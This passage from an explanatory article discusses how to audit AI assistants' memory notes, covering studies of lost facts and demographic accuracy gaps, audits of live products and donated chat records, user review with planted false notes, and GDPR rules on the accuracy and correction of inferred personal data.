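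These experiments measure loss much better than distortion. The facts are mostly invented names and numbers, so they have no stereotypical or flattering version, and a changed value counts as missing. But the histories also include similar facts about other people, which can reveal whether a system confuses them with the user's. One question was which bank worked with the user's budgeting app. Six of seven memory systems named the bank that worked with the app of another person, Alex. Three of the six had stored the right answer but their search failed to use it, and the other three had not stored it properly. Replacing some of the arbitrary facts with matched pairs would let this design test for drift.

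Zhu and colleagues also tested their own questions. A strong model with the full history answered 99% of them correctly, and a separate check flagged 3.7% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. An audit can't reliably detect a three-point gap if many of its questions are bad, especially if the bad ones are more common among one kind of fact.

The cost is modest. Running GPT-6 Luna's rewritten summary through all 18 histories cost at least $3.90. At that rate, a chain of 50 updates for each of 230 users would cost at least $50. The fresh summaries would cost more.

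### Do different users get equally good answers?

An audit can also test whether the notes lead an assistant to serve some users worse than others. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a test of emotional understanding, with questions such as how Kevin will probably feel about an unexpected promotion. The answers shouldn't depend on the user's background. Nine people reviewed the 42 questions, and the researchers removed nine questions whose answers might reasonably depend on the user's background.

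The models answered with no user profile, with profiles of privileged users, and with versions of the same profiles with disadvantaged users. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 91% right with no profile, 80% with the privileged profiles and 77% with the disadvantaged ones. Accuracy changed significantly for 11 of the 15 models, usually for the worse, although GPT-OSS 20B improved from 64% to about 70%. Including the no-profile condition made it possible to see the larger effect. For Claude, adding either kind of profile lowered accuracy by about 11 points or more, while the difference between the two kinds was under 3 points.

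The two versions of each profile differed in many ways at once, so Fang and colleagues also built 81 profiles covering every combination of three genders, three age groups, three religions and three ethnicities. They estimated the effect of each characteristic with a mixed-effects model, a statistical method that accounted for some questions being harder than others. The biases varied between language models. DeepSeek-R1 did better with Christian profiles than with Muslim ones, while Qwen3 4B did much better with Muslim ones.

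Fang and colleagues recommend a similar check before a company releases a memory feature. Developers would run tasks whose answers shouldn't depend on the user and compare accuracy across demographic groups. This doesn't test whether the notes are accurate, but researchers could run the check on stores from the first and tenth passes of the same chain to see whether rewriting widens the accuracy gap between groups.

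### Auditing a live product

An outside researcher can run much of this experiment on a commercial assistant with test accounts and scripted conversations. Leaving one account unused approximates the idle chain, and turning memory off provides the no-memory arm. But the researcher usually can't make the product write a fresh summary from the raw chats, count how many times it has summarized the memories, or stop the company from changing the model during the experiment. Running two identical accounts would at least show how much the stored memories differ by chance.

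Test accounts don't show what happens to real users, whose records are longer and messier. To study real users, researchers have relied on people who download and donate their own data. Dash and colleagues recruited people with at least 100 ChatGPT conversations and 90 days of active use. These requirements suit a study of long-term memory, but people who meet them may not be typical users.

Donated records also have gaps. Dash and colleagues found that some entries looked unsupported because the user had uploaded a file that the judge model couldn't see. In one case the user asked for a cover letter and attached a file, and the entry recorded the user's name. Deleted chats would cause the same problem, so auditors need a category for entries they can't check.

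Privacy protection can also remove evidence that an audit needs. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, analyzed chats from 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, along with 7,051 ChatGPT memory entries. Software replaced names, places and phone numbers with generic labels. This is sensible for sensitive data, but an auditor who sees only a label for a city can't tell whether "lives in Lyon" is correct. Using the same false city throughout one person's record would still let the auditor compare the memories with the chats. Alternatively, the scoring software could run on the donor's computer and send back only the scores.

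Zaman and Hoque conclude that ChatGPT's memory turns passing symptoms into permanent traits, citing examples such as an entry about "a persistent dry cough". They didn't count how often this happened, and their totals don't suggest that memory overrepresents symptoms or high-risk information. Symptoms made up 16% of the health disclosures in conversations but only 4% of those in memory, and high-risk items made up about 3.6% of both conversations and memory entries. To measure how often the distortion occurs, an audit would have to compare each entry with what the user had said and count passing symptoms recorded as temporary as well as those recorded as permanent.

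Users can help by checking the notes, but they need to be asked separately whether they told the assistant something and whether it is true. If the assistant guessed correctly that a user has grandchildren, the answers would be no and then yes. People may also accept a false note because it sounds plausible or pleasant, so auditors should mix in some false notes. Suppose users accept 90% of the assistant's real notes, and earlier tests show that they accept 98% of true notes and 50% of false ones. If x is the share of real notes that are true, then 0.98x + 0.5(1 − x) = 0.9, and x is about 83%. About 17% of the real notes would then be false, although users rejected only 10%. The planted notes should include both flattering and unflattering ones, since people may accept one kind more readily.

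Some users edit their notes, which can hide drift or be mistaken for it, for example if they delete mostly unflattering errors. Auditors should save a copy of the notes before asking users to review anything, and add each later edit to the raw record. If the product keeps no edit history, frequent copies are the best substitute.

### What EU law requires of an inferred note

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date". Companies must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Legal scholars have disagreed about whether this covers opinions and inferences. *Opinions can be Incorrect! In our Opinion* (Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) argues that it does. *Accuracy (Article 5(1)(d) GDPR)*, a legal commentary, explains that a value judgment can be wrong if it rests on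 false facts or a faulty inference. On this view, a company couldn't defend "discouraged about the course" just by calling it an opinion.

Accuracy also depends on why a company holds the data. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius cite the *Nowak* case, about a candidate's exam script. A wrong answer can still be accurate personal data, because the script's purpose is to show what the candidate knew. By the same reasoning, "asked for antibiotics for a cold" is an accurate record of a conversation even though the request was based on a mistake. It is less clear how a court would treat a note meant to personalize future answers. The law doesn't require perfect accuracy, and what counts as a reasonable step may depend on the harm an error could do and the cost of preventing it, which would justify checking a note about an illness more carefully than one about tea.

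People can also demand corrections, but they may have to supply evidence. In *Case C-247/23, Deldits* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that an authority may ask for relevant and sufficient evidence that it can reasonably expect the person to provide. The case concerned gender identity in a public register, and the court ruled that the authority could not demand proof of surgery. *The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data* describes a stricter standard, under which the person must show with objectively verifiable evidence that the replacement is accurate. The engineer could meet that standard for "loves tea" by producing the January chat. Nobody can easily prove that they aren't discouraged, although the chats would show that they never said they were.

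An audit can check memory notes against the original chats only if someone has kept the chats. The GDPR bars companies from keeping personal data longer than necessary, so the possibility of an audit doesn't justify storing every chat forever. A company could instead compare the notes with the chats before it deletes the chats, and mark any claim it could no longer verify.

Outside audits depend on the right of access, which lets people obtain the data a company holds about them, including a profile and the data behind it. Uber drivers have used this right to defend themselves at work (Turki, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, 2026). Proposed changes to the GDPR would weaken workers' data protection rights, according to a European Trade Union Institute study that Turki reports on. EU member states agreed on their negotiating position on the changes in October 2026 (Council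 of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the current definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), but still have to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament.
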